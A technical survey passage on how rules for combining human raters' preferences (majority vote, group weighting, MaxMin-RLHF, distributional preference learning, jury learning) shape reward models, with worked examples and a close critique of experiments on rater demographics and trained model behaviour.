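A developer can reverse a reward model's ranking of two answers by changing the share of ratings that each group of raters supplies. Suppose raters in group 1 prefer answer A to answer B 80% of the time, while raters in group 2 prefer A only 30% of the time. If group 1 supplies 70% of the ratings, the pooled preference for A is 65% (0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 30%), and the Bradley-Terry formula gives A a reward 0.62 higher than B's. If group 1 supplies only 30% of the ratings and both groups' preferences stay the same, the pooled preference for A is 45%, and the reward model ranks B above A by 0.20.

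This difference affects how the model behaves after reinforcement learning. Suppose the starting model gives each answer half the time, and the penalty for moving away from it has a strength of 0.5. Training would then raise A's share to 78% with the first pool and lower it to 40% with the second.

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) shows that a single reward model always averages groups in this way, weighting each by its share of the feedback. A group that works faster or longer therefore gets more weight than its share of the raters. The researchers used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of users with different tastes, then trained reward models on different mixtures of their feedback. With equal groups, the reward model predicted 67% of one group's choices and 70% of the other's. When the first group outnumbered the second by ten to one, it predicted 72% of the larger group's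 choices but only 42% of the smaller group's, which is worse than guessing.

### The same ratings under seven rules

Developers can combine ratings in other ways. The table applies seven rules to 100 ratings from the first pool above. Group 1 gave 70 of the ratings, 56 of them for A, and group 2 gave 30, nine of them for A. Group 1 makes up 30% of the chatbot's users, which determines the population weights.

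| Rule | What goes into training | Preference for A | Reward gap | Who loses influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | One record saying A is better | 100% | No upper limit | The 35 raters who chose B |
| Mean | One record with the share for A | 65% | +0.62 | Group 2, because it is outnumbered |
| Unanimous pairs only | Nothing | – | – | Everyone who rated this pair |
| Every rating | 65 records for A and 35 for B | 65% | +0.62 | Group 2, because it is outnumbered |
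| Equal group weights | Ratings weighted so that each group counts for half | 55% | +0.20 | Group 1's raters, who each count less than half as much as group 2's |
| Population weights | Ratings weighted to match the users | 45% | −0.20 | Group 1's raters, who each count less than a fifth as much as group 2's |
| Each rater predicted separately | 100 raters' choices, kept apart | Set later | Set later | Nobody, until the developer combines the predictions |

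Majority vote discards the disagreement among raters and treats the winning response as certainly better. If a reward model is trained only on the label "A is better", it can always lower its loss by scoring A further above B, so only other data or limits on training keep the difference in scores from growing.

Developers rarely have 100 ratings of one pair, but majority votes also exaggerate preferences in small panels. If three raters drawn at random from this pool judge each of many similar pairs, the majority picks A 72% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of 0.94 instead of 0.62. Keeping only unanimous pairs exaggerates the preference more. The three raters would agree on about 32% of the pairs and pick A in 86% of those, for a gap of 1.86. A developer who drops contested pairs to get cleaner data can therefore end up with a reward model whose gap in favour of the majority view is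 three times as large as the full pool's ratings imply.

*Dealing with Disagreements* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) describes another fault of majority voting. Two sentences may contain the same phrase but go to different raters. If most raters of one sentence find the phrase offensive and most raters of the other do not, the sentences get opposite labels, and a model is trained on contradictory data even though every rater was consistent.

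When raters choose between two answers, using the mean or the full set of ratings produces the same reward gap. When they give scores, the mean can hide disagreement. The survey *Bridging the Gap* (2023) describes a translation project that averaged ratings of one to five stars into a single training score. An average of three stars could mean that everyone found a translation mediocre, or that half the raters gave it five stars and half gave it one. Keeping every rating preserves that difference, but it also preserves slips and careless answers. If the developer also stores who gave each rating, they can still apply any of the other rules later.

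The result of weighting groups equally depends on how the developer defines the groups. If the developer split group 2 into younger and older raters with identical views, each of the three groups would count for a third. The preference for A would fall from 55% to 47%, and B would win.

### Predicting each rater separately

Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues tested an alternative to combining ratings before training. They used 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, each labelled as hateful or not by about three of 18 raters. One model learned only the majority labels. Another had a separate final layer for each rater, as in Orlikowski and colleagues' later study of demographics. It predicted all 18 raters' labels for each post, then took a majority vote of those predictions.

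The second model matched the real majority labels slightly better. Its F1 score, which combines the share of flagged posts that were hateful with the share of hateful posts it flagged, was 59.5 out of 100, compared with 57.3 for the simpler model. Training took only about two minutes longer. The gain came entirely from fewer false alarms. The second model found 60% of the hateful posts, while the simpler one found 69%, so a platform whose main goal is to catch hate speech might prefer majority labels.

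Predicting each rater's labels separately also shows where raters are likely to disagree. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues found that the spread of the predicted labels corresponded to the spread of the real ones more closely than standard measures of a model's uncertainty did. A developer could use the predicted spread to identify contested cases and send them to a person.

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets developers decide whose predicted ratings count. The developer specifies the makeup of a 12-person jury, such as six women and six men. The system draws matching raters from the dataset, predicts how toxic each would rate a comment, from 0 to 4, and averages the predictions. It repeats this with many juries and reports the median result.

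The system can also find the smallest change to the jury that would reverse a decision. Suppose a comment counts as toxic if its average score is above 1, and the model predicts that members of one group would score it 0.8 and members of another 1.6. A jury of 12 people from the first group would find the comment not toxic. Replacing three of them with members of the second group would raise the average to exactly 1, so reversing the decision would take four replacements.

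Gordon and colleagues trained the system on the Kumar dataset. Its average error for individual raters was 0.61 points, compared with 0.90 for a model that made the same prediction for every rater and 0.81 for one given only raters' groups. The error for Black raters fell the most, from 1.12 to 0.65. Fleisig and colleagues got no benefit from rater IDs on this dataset, but they supplied the IDs as text, whereas this system learned a numerical profile for each rater.

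In a further study, 16 online moderators composed juries with 2.9 times as many non-white members as the dataset's usual mix of raters. These juries changed 14% of the decisions. This shows that the choice of jury matters, but not that the new decisions were better. The jurors are also simulated, so they cannot consider an argument or object to how the system represents them. A reward model could use a jury's average prediction as the reward, but the experiments covered only toxicity.

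### Training for the worst-off group

Some methods leave the ratings separate and change what the language model aims for. Chakraborty and colleagues' MaxMin-RLHF trains one reward model per group and then maximizes:

lowest average reward of any group − penalty for moving away from the starting model

At each step, the developer finds the group with the lowest average reward and updates the language model to raise that average. The method does not require demographic data. The developer can form the groups by starting with several reward models, assigning each rater to the one that best predicts their choices, refitting the models, and repeating until the assignments stop changing.

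In the opening example, the reward gap between A and B is +1.39 for group 1 and −0.85 for group 2. If the developer sets each group's zero point halfway between the rewards for the two answers and ignores the penalty, the best policy is to give each answer half the time, because favoring either answer would push one group's average reward below zero.

That result depends on the zero point, which the ratings do not determine. If the developer gives B a reward of zero in both groups, group 2 gets a negative reward whenever the model answers A, so the model should always answer B. If the developer gives A a reward of zero instead, the model should always answer A. The developer has to decide how to compare one group's rewards with another's before identifying the worst-off group.

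Chakraborty and colleagues' results are promising for groups whose wishes are compatible. In one test, 80% of simulated raters preferred positive film reviews and 20% preferred short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced positive but wordy reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced short, positive ones. In a test with a larger model, GPT-4 preferred the MaxMin model's answers to the original model's 57.5% of the time when judging for the larger group and 60% when judging for the smaller. With a single reward model trained on a ten-to-one mixture of the groups' preferences, the figures were 55.1% and 45.1%. The larger group lost nothing, but this test used only 50 prompts and simulated users. Groups that want opposite answers to the same question would have to give something up.

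A small group also provides little data for its own reward model. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) repeated the film review experiment with smaller minorities and found that MaxMin-RLHF served both groups similarly well only once the minority share reached about 20%. Their method learns a set of traits from everyone's ratings, then estimates for each group only how much weight it puts on each trait. If all groups like clear answers, for instance, the larger group's ratings help the model recognize clarity for the smaller one. The method improved win rates over MaxMin-RLHF by up to 20%.

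Mukherjee and colleagues also prove that, under their assumptions, the group with the lowest reward is the one whose ideal model would spread its answers most evenly. Such a group may have weak preferences, or its members may disagree. The method could therefore favour a group that cares little about the outcome over one that cares a lot.

*APPA* (2026) objects that MaxMin-RLHF updates the model for only one group at a time and ignores the others. Its method instead gives every group a weight and adjusts the weights during training. The two approaches are similar, though. *MPO* (2025) shows that maximizing the lowest reward is the same as maximizing a weighted sum of the groups' rewards, with the weights chosen to make that sum as low as possible.

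### Preferences of different strength

A choice between two answers shows little about how much the outcome matters to the rater. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine a chatbot that advises US school students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students. Trained on their choices, the chatbot stops mentioning the grants, which slightly helps most users and badly harms the few who need the money.

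Suppose 80% of students have a high income, and an answer about the grants is worth 1 point less to them than the alternative. To the other 20%, it is worth 20 points more. The average benefit is 3.2 points, so a developer who could measure benefits directly would include the information. But under the Bradley-Terry formula, the high-income students choose the grants answer 27% of the time and the low-income students nearly always. The pooled preference for it is about 42%, so the reward model ranks it below the alternative. The pooled preference would stay the same even if the answer were worth 200 points more to the low-income students, because they already choose it almost every time.

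Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a reward model trained on pooled choices ranks answers by their Borda count, a measure from voting theory. An answer's Borda count here is the average probability that raters choose it over each of the other answers. A rater who wants answer A to win could exploit this by claiming to prefer a poor answer C to A's close rival B, which lowers B's count.

Their remedy, distributional preference learning, predicts a range of rewards for each answer instead of a single number. In one version, the reward model outputs an average μ and a standard deviation σ, and the probability that A beats B is:

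P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. If raters disagree about an answer for reasons the data doesn't record, the model can fit their choices better with a larger σ for that answer. Fitting the model doesn't require data on who the raters were, but a large σ doesn't show who disagreed or why.

The researchers tested the method on Anthropic's early preference data, in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. They also collected jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one for 25% of these prompts. A distributional model that scored each answer by the bottom 1% of its predicted rewards did so for only 13%, though its accuracy on helpfulness was about two percentage points lower. Using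 the average instead of the bottom 1% raised the rate to 32%, so the improvement came from scoring contested answers cautiously.

The same caution would make the Pell Grant problem worse. The lowest predicted rewards for an answer about grants would reflect the ratings of students who find it irrelevant, so the chatbot would be even more likely to leave grants out. Avoiding answers that raters disagree about protects people when the disagreement is about harm, but not when a minority needs something that the majority doesn't.

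### How far training can miss the average

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask whether training on comparisons at least satisfies users on average. They assume that each answer has a benefit between 0 and 1 for each user, and that users choose between answers according to their own Bradley-Terry formula. Distortion is the worst-case value of this ratio:

distortion = best achievable average benefit / average benefit after training

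A distortion of 1 is perfect. If each user compares only one pair, no method can guarantee a distortion below:

(s / 2) × (1 + exp(−s)) / (1 − exp(−s))

The number s measures how closely users' choices follow the benefits they get. If s is 1, a user who gets the full benefit from one answer and none from the other picks the better answer 73% of the time, and the limit is 1.08. If s is 5, that user picks the better answer 99.3% of the time, and the limit is 2.5. More consistent raters make the problem worse because their choices reveal less about how strongly they feel.

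An example shows why no method can do better. Let s be 5, and suppose 20% of users get a benefit of 1 from answer A and nothing from any other answer. The remaining 80% get 0.1 from every answer except A. The average benefit is 0.20 for A and 0.08 for each of the others, yet every answer, including A, wins about half its comparisons. The data looks the same whichever answer has the highest average benefit, so collecting more doesn't help identify that answer.

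RLHF and DPO can do worse than this limit. When choices follow benefits closely, their distortion is at least about twice the minimum, and it can grow exponentially with s if the model has to stay close to its starting point. The exponential case is less worrying because it requires raters to compare answers very different from those the starting model usually gives. Gölz and colleagues leave open what happens when both answers come from the starting model, which is closer to normal practice.

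They also show that Nash learning from human feedback reaches the minimum. It looks for a model that no permitted alternative would beat on average in head-to-head votes. The limit applies to any method when each user makes one comparison. With several comparisons per user, a more elaborate method might use patterns in each person's choices, but RLHF and Nash learning don't.

A chatbot can sometimes avoid the conflict by giving people different answers. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extend Nash learning to a model that is told which groups each user belongs to. For every group on a list, including overlapping ones, their method comes close to the best distortion that Gölz and colleagues found possible for a whole population. If nearly everyone in a group has the same favourite answer and the model is allowed to give it,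 that group's distortion approaches 1.

They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees, turning each person's ratings into a single simulated comparison for training. The worst-served group's distortion was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning. Taste in coffee suits the method well because one person's choice doesn't affect anyone else. Separate answers work less well when they affect other people. For example, a chatbot that provides insults about a minority might better serve a user who enjoys them, but not the people insulted.

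### When disagreement is error and when it is information

Using any of these methods requires a view on whether disagreement is a fault in the data. *Toward Annotator Group Bias in Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Thekinen and colleagues, 2021) treats it as one. The paper assumes that each comment has a true label and that how often raters get it wrong depends partly on their demographic group. Its method starts with the majority vote, then repeatedly estimates each rater's tendencies and corrects the labels to account for them. Knowing a rater's group helps most when the rater has given too few ratings to be judged individually.

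In the Wikipedia data, native English speakers labelled 16.9% of comments toxic and other raters 11.8%. Women labelled 16.4% toxic and men 12.1%. Some non-native speakers may plausibly have missed insults, which would be a mistake. The gap between women and men could well be a difference in what they find acceptable, but the method corrects both gaps in the same way.

*The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on rating, takes nearly the opposite position. It argues that majority voting silences minority perspectives and typically defaults to a Western, white and male view. Majority voting does, by definition, override a minority that disagrees with the rest of the pool, but whose view prevails depends on who the raters are. In a pool like InstructGPT's, which had many Southeast Asian raters, a majority vote could silence quite different people.

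In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, Kraus and Kroll (2025) argue that the answer depends on the task. They distinguish three kinds:

- Manifest content is directly observable, such as how often a name appears in a document. Disagreement is error.
- Latent patterns can be defined in guidelines but leave some real ambiguity, such as what a blurred image shows.
- Latent projective content requires raters to draw on their own beliefs and experience, such as whether a remark is sexist. Disagreement is largely information.

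They criticize researchers who discard all disagreement. They also criticize those who keep every rating, because raters get tired and misread instructions even on subjective tasks. Forcing agreement can make the results useless. In one project they describe, researchers defined violence on television so rigidly that raters agreed with one another but put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, which few viewers would have done.

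Kraus and Kroll's categories help with planning, but one chatbot answer can belong to all three. An answer about abortion law may misstate a time limit, use an ambiguous term and take a moral position. A single preference between two such answers mixes error with information, so developers would need to ask raters separate questions to tell the two apart. Kraus and Kroll recommend a small pilot in which researchers examine each disagreement and check whether clearer instructions would resolve it.

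Statistics can also help distinguish differences in taste from random errors. *TASTE* (2026), a dataset of designers' preferences between AI-generated graphics, includes a test based on voting cycles. Suppose a third of raters rank three designs A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A, which completes a cycle. Frequent cycles suggest factions with different tastes, because random errors around a shared ranking rarely produce them. However, two factions with exactly opposite rankings would produce no cycles, since the larger one would win every vote. *TASTE* therefore combines this test with two others.

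Knowing what people want is not a reason to give it to them. *Position* (2026), which argues for aligning AI with people's aspirations instead of their flaws, proposes a non-negotiable minimum standard that would rule out many preferences people have. For example, a developer can record that a rater consistently prefers racist jokes, which is accurate information about the rater, without training on that preference. But someone has to set the standard, and people also disagree about where to set it.

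No rule for combining ratings is neutral between groups. Counting every rating equally favours the largest group in the pool. Giving each group equal weight favours members of small groups. Weighting groups by their share of a population favours the largest group in that population, and the developer has to choose the population, such as current users, a country's residents or the people an answer affects. Leaving out a pair of answers that raters disagree on is not neutral either, because the reward model will still score those answers using what it learned from other pairs. A developer can at least choose a rule before seeing which answers it favours, publish it, and report how often another reasonable rule would have reversed the result.

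### Small groups and sensitive data

Giving a small group more weight also gives more weight to the random error in its ratings. If five of 100 ratings come from group 2 and the developer weights the two groups equally, each of those five counts 19 times as much as one from group 1. The result is only about as precise as an ordinary average of 19 ratings. One careless person in the smaller group could move the preference for A by 10 percentage points.

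Combining characteristics makes the groups smaller still. Gordon and colleagues tested their system on ratings from 11,262 people, only 54 of whom were conservative Hispanic men. Their software does not fill a jury seat if too few raters match the description. Brodkey and colleagues avoid training a separate model for each combination of groups, but their error limit still depends on how many ratings come from each group. Reaching the same limit for a group that makes up 5% of users takes about ten times as many total comparisons as for one that makes up half.

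When a model predicts each rater's labels separately, it can run short of labels from individual people rather than from groups. In a second dataset, of emotions in Reddit posts, Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues found that 29 of 82 raters had labelled fewer than 1,000 posts. Some had no examples of an emotion that the model was supposed to predict for them. With all 82 raters, separate predictions beat majority labels for only two of six emotions. Without the 29, they did so for four, though most of the differences were small. Leaving out raters who labelled few posts improves the predictions but could also remove a group that joined late or worked part-time.

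Most of these methods also need personal data about raters. To weight groups or fill jury seats, a developer has to record characteristics such as race, sexuality, disability or politics, and detailed profiles can identify raters even without names. Brodkey and colleagues' method also requires the user's group membership each time the chatbot answers.

Developers can reduce the amount of data they hold. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF* (2025) examines an approach in which each group keeps its own ratings and reward model. A central server sends out answers and gets back only the groups' rewards, which it combines. Developers can also group raters by how they rate, as MaxMin-RLHF can do and as *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) proposes for subjective tasks. They then need to record which ratings came from the same person, but don't need to ask demographic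 questions. Without demographic data, however, they can't check whether the resulting groups include the people whose views a majority vote would have overridden.

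## What different raters and rating designs do to the trained model

Differences between raters, scales or aggregation rules matter to a chatbot's users only if they change how the trained model behaves. Few researchers have tested whether they do. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) collected ratings in the US and Germany, trained seven language models on different selections of those ratings, and compared what the models wrote.

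### How the groups rated

The researchers took prompts about gender from public test sets and had an uncensored language model answer them. For some answers, they told the model to write as a Republican voter, a believer in patriarchy, an empathetic person or a supporter of equality. One prompt asked why Australian women are "so aggressive and stupid", and the model's answer accepted the premise.

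The raters were 1,095 people recruited through Prolific, split about evenly between the two countries. Each rated five of 1,761 prompt-response pairs, so a pair received about 3.1 ratings on average. Raters used a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" to judge whether the answer was toxic, stereotyped, helpful, sensitive and open, and emotionally aware, meaning that it recognized and considered the user's emotions. Although they first read a short definition of each quality, raters of the same pair gave different scores about 85% of the time, counting differences as small as "agree" against "strongly agree".

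Ali and colleagues then estimated how each demographic characteristic affected the ratings, with a separate baseline for each rater and for each of the five ways of prompting the answering model (with one of the four instructions, or with none). The table gives the seven significant results. Its last column converts each odds ratio into a percentage, assuming 40% of the comparison group agreed with the statement.

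| Raters | Compared with | Statement about the answer | Odds ratio | Share agreeing, if 40% of the comparison group did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | Women | Toxic | 0.82 | 35% |
| Men | Women | Stereotyped | 0.79 | 35% |
| Aged 51 to 60 | Aged 18 to 30 | Helpful | 0.59 | 28% |
| Conservatives | Liberals | Sensitive and open | 1.28 | 46% |
| Conservatives | Liberals | Emotionally aware | 1.27 | 46% |
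| Black | White | Sensitive and open | 1.58 | 51% |
| Black | White | Emotionally aware | 1.44 | 49% |

The paper's abstract describes the first result as men rating the answers "18% less toxic" than women did. The 18% is a difference in odds, calculated after merging the five rating points into three. In this example, it amounts to five percentage points. The abstract also gives the difference between conservatives and liberals on emotional awareness as 27.9%, which is the figure for sensitivity. The correct figure is 27.1%, so the error hardly changes the result, though anyone who quotes the abstract will repeat it.

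The analysis contains 70 comparisons, of which three or four would fall below p = 0.05 by chance if no groups differed. Men's lower ratings for stereotyping, older raters' lower ratings for helpfulness, and Black raters' higher ratings for sensitivity remain significant after a strict correction for the number of comparisons. The differences between women and men on toxicity (p = 0.002) and between liberals and conservatives on emotional awareness (p = 0.01) do not. Americans and Germans did not differ significantly on any of the five qualities.

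### Models trained on one group's ratings

For the first training experiment, Ali and colleagues made pairs of datasets with equal numbers of ratings, such as one with ratings from women and one with ratings from men. They then used DPO to train seven uncensored open models on each dataset. DPO needs a preferred and a rejected answer, so they treated the better-rated answer as preferred. GPT-4o-mini then scored the trained models' answers for toxicity from 0 to 1 and marked whether each was emotionally aware.

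Averaged over the seven models, the differences were:

- Training on women's ratings gave toxicity scores 0.035 lower than training on men's (p = 0.002).
- Training on liberals' ratings gave emotional awareness scores 0.049 higher than training on conservatives' (p = 0.010).
- Training on white raters' ratings gave emotional awareness scores 0.046 higher than training on Black raters' (p = 0.001).

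A difference of 0.049 means about five more answers in every 100 counted as emotionally aware. The gaps appeared only in the quality the raters had judged. For example, models trained on women's toxicity ratings did not differ in emotional awareness from those trained on men's.

This is the most direct evidence so far that changing the raters can change the model, because the starting models and the number of ratings stayed the same. A rater's general strictness largely cancels out when they compare answers, so the gaps probably come from which answers each group preferred.

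These differences could also come from which people happened to take part. The 138 Black participants supplied about 690 ratings of each quality, so the matching white dataset can't have been much larger. All seven models learned from the same two small datasets, so any quirk in one of them would push all seven in the same direction. The p-values account for variation between models but not for chance differences in who the raters were. Training models on two random samples of white raters, each with 690 ratings, would show how large a gap chance alone produces, but the paper reports no such control.

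The two datasets may also have differed in more than race. Nearly half the participants lived in Germany, so if most of the Black participants were American, the comparison between Black and white raters was also partly a comparison between countries and languages. The regression adjusted for country, but matching the number of ratings in the two datasets does not.

GPT-4o-mini scored the trained models, and its scores may match one group's standards better than the other's. Models trained on Black raters' ratings scored lower for emotional awareness than those trained on white raters' ratings, even though Black raters had seen more of it in the original answers. One explanation is that GPT-4o-mini's scoring is closer to white raters' idea of emotional awareness. The models trained on Black raters' ratings might seem more emotionally aware to Black users, but the experiment did not test this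 because neither group rated the trained models. The researchers compared GPT-4o-mini's scores with those of two human experts on 50 answers and found 85% agreement. With so few answers, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 75% to 95%, and they did not test whether the scores favour one group's standards.

Ali and colleagues also treat lower toxicity as better, so a model that refused every question about gender would get the best possible score, 0. They collected ratings of helpfulness but did not score the trained models on it. They also tested the models on 1,000 general-knowledge questions, and most scores changed by less than three percentage points. This makes widespread damage to the models' knowledge unlikely, but the test would not reveal whether a model had become evasive.

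### Finer scales

The second experiment compared three versions of the toxicity ratings. Training on the five-point ratings lowered the models' toxicity by 0.242 compared with no training. Merging the ratings into three points gave a reduction of 0.225, and merging them into two gave 0.198. The paper's claim that the finer scale was 22% more effective comes from comparing the five-point and two-point results.

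Ali and colleagues converted five-point ratings to the shorter scales instead of asking raters to use those scales, and for the two-point version they discarded every "neutral". The experiment therefore measures the harm done by discarding detail that raters had already given. They recommend collecting ratings on each scale directly.

Converting the ratings probably also reduced the number of usable comparisons, because two answers with the same rating have no winner. Suppose ratings are spread evenly over the five points. Two answers then get different ratings 80% of the time, but this falls to 64% on the three-point version and 32% on the two-point version. It is therefore surprising that the two-point ratings did so well. A developer who has five-point ratings should keep them, but the result is weak evidence for asking raters to use a finer scale.

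### Keeping disagreement or averaging it

The third experiment compared five ways of handling raters who disagreed about toxicity. The reductions are again relative to no training. The size of the dataset and the rate of disagreement determine the numbers of labels.

| Method | Labels available | Reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 5,475 | 0.242 |
| Average, rounded to the nearest point | 1,761 | 0.229 |
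| Majority vote | 1,761 | 0.158 |
| One rater's rating per item | 1,761 | 0.146 |
| Full consensus only | about 260 | 0.039 |

Ali and colleagues found that keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority vote did, and they conclude from this that disagreement "carries meaningful signal". But averaging the ratings, which also erases disagreement, did almost as well as keeping them all, and they describe those two methods as performing comparably.

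The amount of data explains much of the pattern. The researchers equalized it when comparing demographic groups, but not here. Keeping every rating provided about three times as many labels as majority vote and about 20 times as many as full consensus. The most informative comparison is with using one rater's rating per item, because both methods use unaltered individual ratings. The extra reduction of 0.096 therefore comes from having more ratings. Averaging achieved nearly the same gain by turning the extra ratings into more reliable labels.

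Majority vote did little better than one rater, probably because three people choosing among five points often have no majority. If their ratings were independent and evenly spread, all three would differ 48% of the time, and the researchers broke such ties at random. Majority vote would likely do better with more raters or fewer options. The poor result for full consensus is less likely to be a quirk of the design, because discarding contested items always leaves less data. But to test fairly whether the contested items were especially valuable, researchers would need to compare the 260 unanimous items with 260 others.

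The results support using everything the raters supplied, but they do not show that a model learns something from disagreement that it can't learn from an average. Toxicity may also be a poor test for this, since the evaluation counted any reduction as an improvement and did not measure whether the models served the minority of raters better.

### Raters compared with design choices

Each reduction of around 0.2 is the difference between a trained model and an untrained one, while the gap of 0.035 is between a model trained on women's ratings and one trained on men's. The sizes are therefore not directly comparable. The next table shows the toxicity results on the same basis.

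| Comparison between trained models | Difference in toxicity | What else differed |
|---|---|---|
| Women's or men's ratings | 0.035 | The particular answers each group rated |
| Five points or two | 0.044 | "Neutral" ratings dropped from the two-point version |
| Every rating or the average | 0.013 | About three times as many labels |
| Average or majority vote | 0.071 | – |
| Every rating or majority vote | 0.084 | About three times as many labels |
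| Every rating or full consensus | 0.203 | About 20 times as many labels |

On this basis, replacing an all-male pool with an all-female one had about the same effect as changing the scale from two points to five. Changing the aggregation rule could have a larger or smaller effect than either, depending on the rules compared.

A developer is more likely to raise the share of women in a pool from 50% to 70% than to replace every man. If the effect grows in proportion, that would lower toxicity by only about 0.007. A developer who switches from majority vote to averages, however, gets the whole effect of that change. Prompts about gender were also likely to bring out differences between women and men, and other subjects might produce smaller ones. But the experiment measured only average toxicity, and two models with equal averages could still treat particular subjects very differently because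 they had different raters.

The training method also made a large difference. In a fourth experiment, Ali and colleagues trained models on the toxicity and emotional awareness ratings together. DPO reduced toxicity by 0.159, while Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that generates several answers to each prompt and compares them, reduced it by only 0.020. GRPO requires assigning rewards to new answers that no participant had rated, which may have put it at a disadvantage with so few ratings.

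The same experiment suggests that the models learned a fairly general idea of a good answer. Training on toxicity ratings alone raised emotional awareness by 0.068, which was not significantly less than the 0.083 increase from training on emotional awareness ratings. So even if raters answer a carefully worded question about one quality, training on their answers can change other qualities.

### Whose opinions trained models resemble

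Companies don't publish experiments like this on their own rater pools. Outsiders have instead compared finished models' opinions with those of different groups of people. In an influential early example, *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues put 1,498 multiple-choice questions from US opinion surveys to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs and compared the answers with those of 60 demographic groups.

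Their similarity score runs from 0 to 1 and accounts for the order of the options. Suppose a question has four ordered options, and half of a group chooses the first and half the second. If the model always chooses the second, half of the group's answers would have to move one step to match it, an average of 0.5 steps. The greatest possible distance is three steps, so the similarity is 1 − 0.5/3, or about 0.83.

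OpenAI's davinci, which was not trained on human feedback, was about equally similar to very conservative Americans (0.772) and liberal ones (0.774). For text-davinci-003, a later model trained with RLHF, the scores were 0.661 and 0.721. Similarity to people earning under $30,000 fell from 0.801 to 0.692, and similarity to those earning $100,000 or more fell from 0.777 to 0.708. The later model was less similar to all four groups than davinci, but it was closer to the liberal and wealthier groups than to the very conservative and lower-income ones. One reason for the overall drop is that text-davinci-003 typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single option, while real groups are divided.

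The groups that OpenAI's feedback-trained models resembled most were somewhat similar to InstructGPT's raters, who were mostly young and university-educated. Santurkar and colleagues warn against concluding that the raters explain the match, because the raters and data behind OpenAI's commercial models were not public. The match is also loose, since many of the InstructGPT raters who described themselves were Filipino or Bangladeshi, while every group in the surveys was American. AI21's feedback-trained model did not shift in the same way, so human feedback doesn't always pull a model towards the views of educated liberals.

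*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) tested seven open reward models on 493 of the survey questions, converting the rewards for the possible answers into probabilities. The reward models best matched people from the American South with less formal education, nearly the opposite of what Santurkar and colleagues found for OpenAI's language models. How well a reward model matched people overall depended mostly on which model it was, with similarity to PRISM's participants as a whole ranging from 0.732 to 0.930. But the models ranked the groups in a broadly similar order, with an average correlation of 0.67.

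Part of this may come from how rewards are converted into percentages. If a reward model gives all four answers nearly the same reward, each answer gets about 25%. The model would then best match the most evenly divided groups, even if it had learned nothing about their views. Elle collected most of the data in 2024, so the results describe older models.

*On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) reports that models match opinion in countries such as the US, Canada and Chile better than in Myanmar or Egypt. Changing the language of the questions improved the match in more than 82% of 240 cases. A model's raters are the same whichever language a user writes in, so at least some of the match must depend on something other than the raters. In its review of this research, *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) cautions that many conclusions, including favourable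 ones, rest on evaluations of a narrow range of demographic groups.

### Other sources of a model's leanings

A model could resemble a group because members of that group rated its answers, because they wrote much of the text it first learned from, or because the example answers it imitated happened to express similar views. Several experiments have held the ratings fixed, or removed political content from them, to see how much of the resemblance remains.

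In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) compared ten leading reward models built on Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma language models. They recorded the reward each model gave to every word in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as what, in one word, is the greatest thing ever. Llama-based reward models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "freedom" and "success", relatively higher, while Gemma-based ones favoured words about relationships, such as "love" and "family". The underlying language models showed the same difference in the probabilities they gave these words before any reward training.

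They then trained their own reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma, using identical preference data and settings. The two reward models differed most at the start of training. With about 77,000 comparisons, the difference shrank during the first third of training but then remained. With another dataset, roughly 100,000 comparisons removed most of the difference. Reward models based on Qwen, a third model family, still differed from the other two after 100,000 comparisons.

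Identical choices by raters can therefore produce reward models with different values. Preference data still has an influence, since it narrowed the gap between the two models. One-word answers are a limited test, but Christian and colleagues cite earlier work that found similar patterns in longer ones. In the experiment by Ali and colleagues, the starting model can't explain the gaps between groups, because each starting model was trained on each group's ratings. Two companies' chatbots, however, could easily differ because they started from different models.

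The example answers that models imitate before RLHF also affect the trained model. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) asked Llama and Qwen models 550 questions on 11 contested topics at many points during training, and used GPT-4o to classify each answer as supporting, opposing or neutral. When a small Llama model was trained on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, its probability of giving a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38, mostly in the first tenth of training. Training it instead on Alpaca, a set of machine-written examples, barely changed that probability but raised the probability of a supporting answer by 0.15.

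Later training on a standard preference dataset usually changed the models' positions less. Bhatia and colleagues found that the preferred and rejected answers in such datasets tend to express nearly the same values, so choosing between them provides little information about values. When they built a dataset in which the two answers took clearly different positions, preference training did reshape the models. The standard data still had some sizeable effects, raising support for action on climate change by 0.20 with the reinforcement learning algorithm commonly used in RLHF and by 0.27 with another method.

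These results suggest why a change of raters might have no visible effect on a model's politics. If both answers to a question about immigration take the same side, a liberal and a conservative rater can choose between them only on style or accuracy. The people who write example answers may have more influence. At OpenAI, InstructGPT's contractors both wrote example answers and rated the model's answers, so a proven link between their politics and the model's would not show that their ratings caused it.

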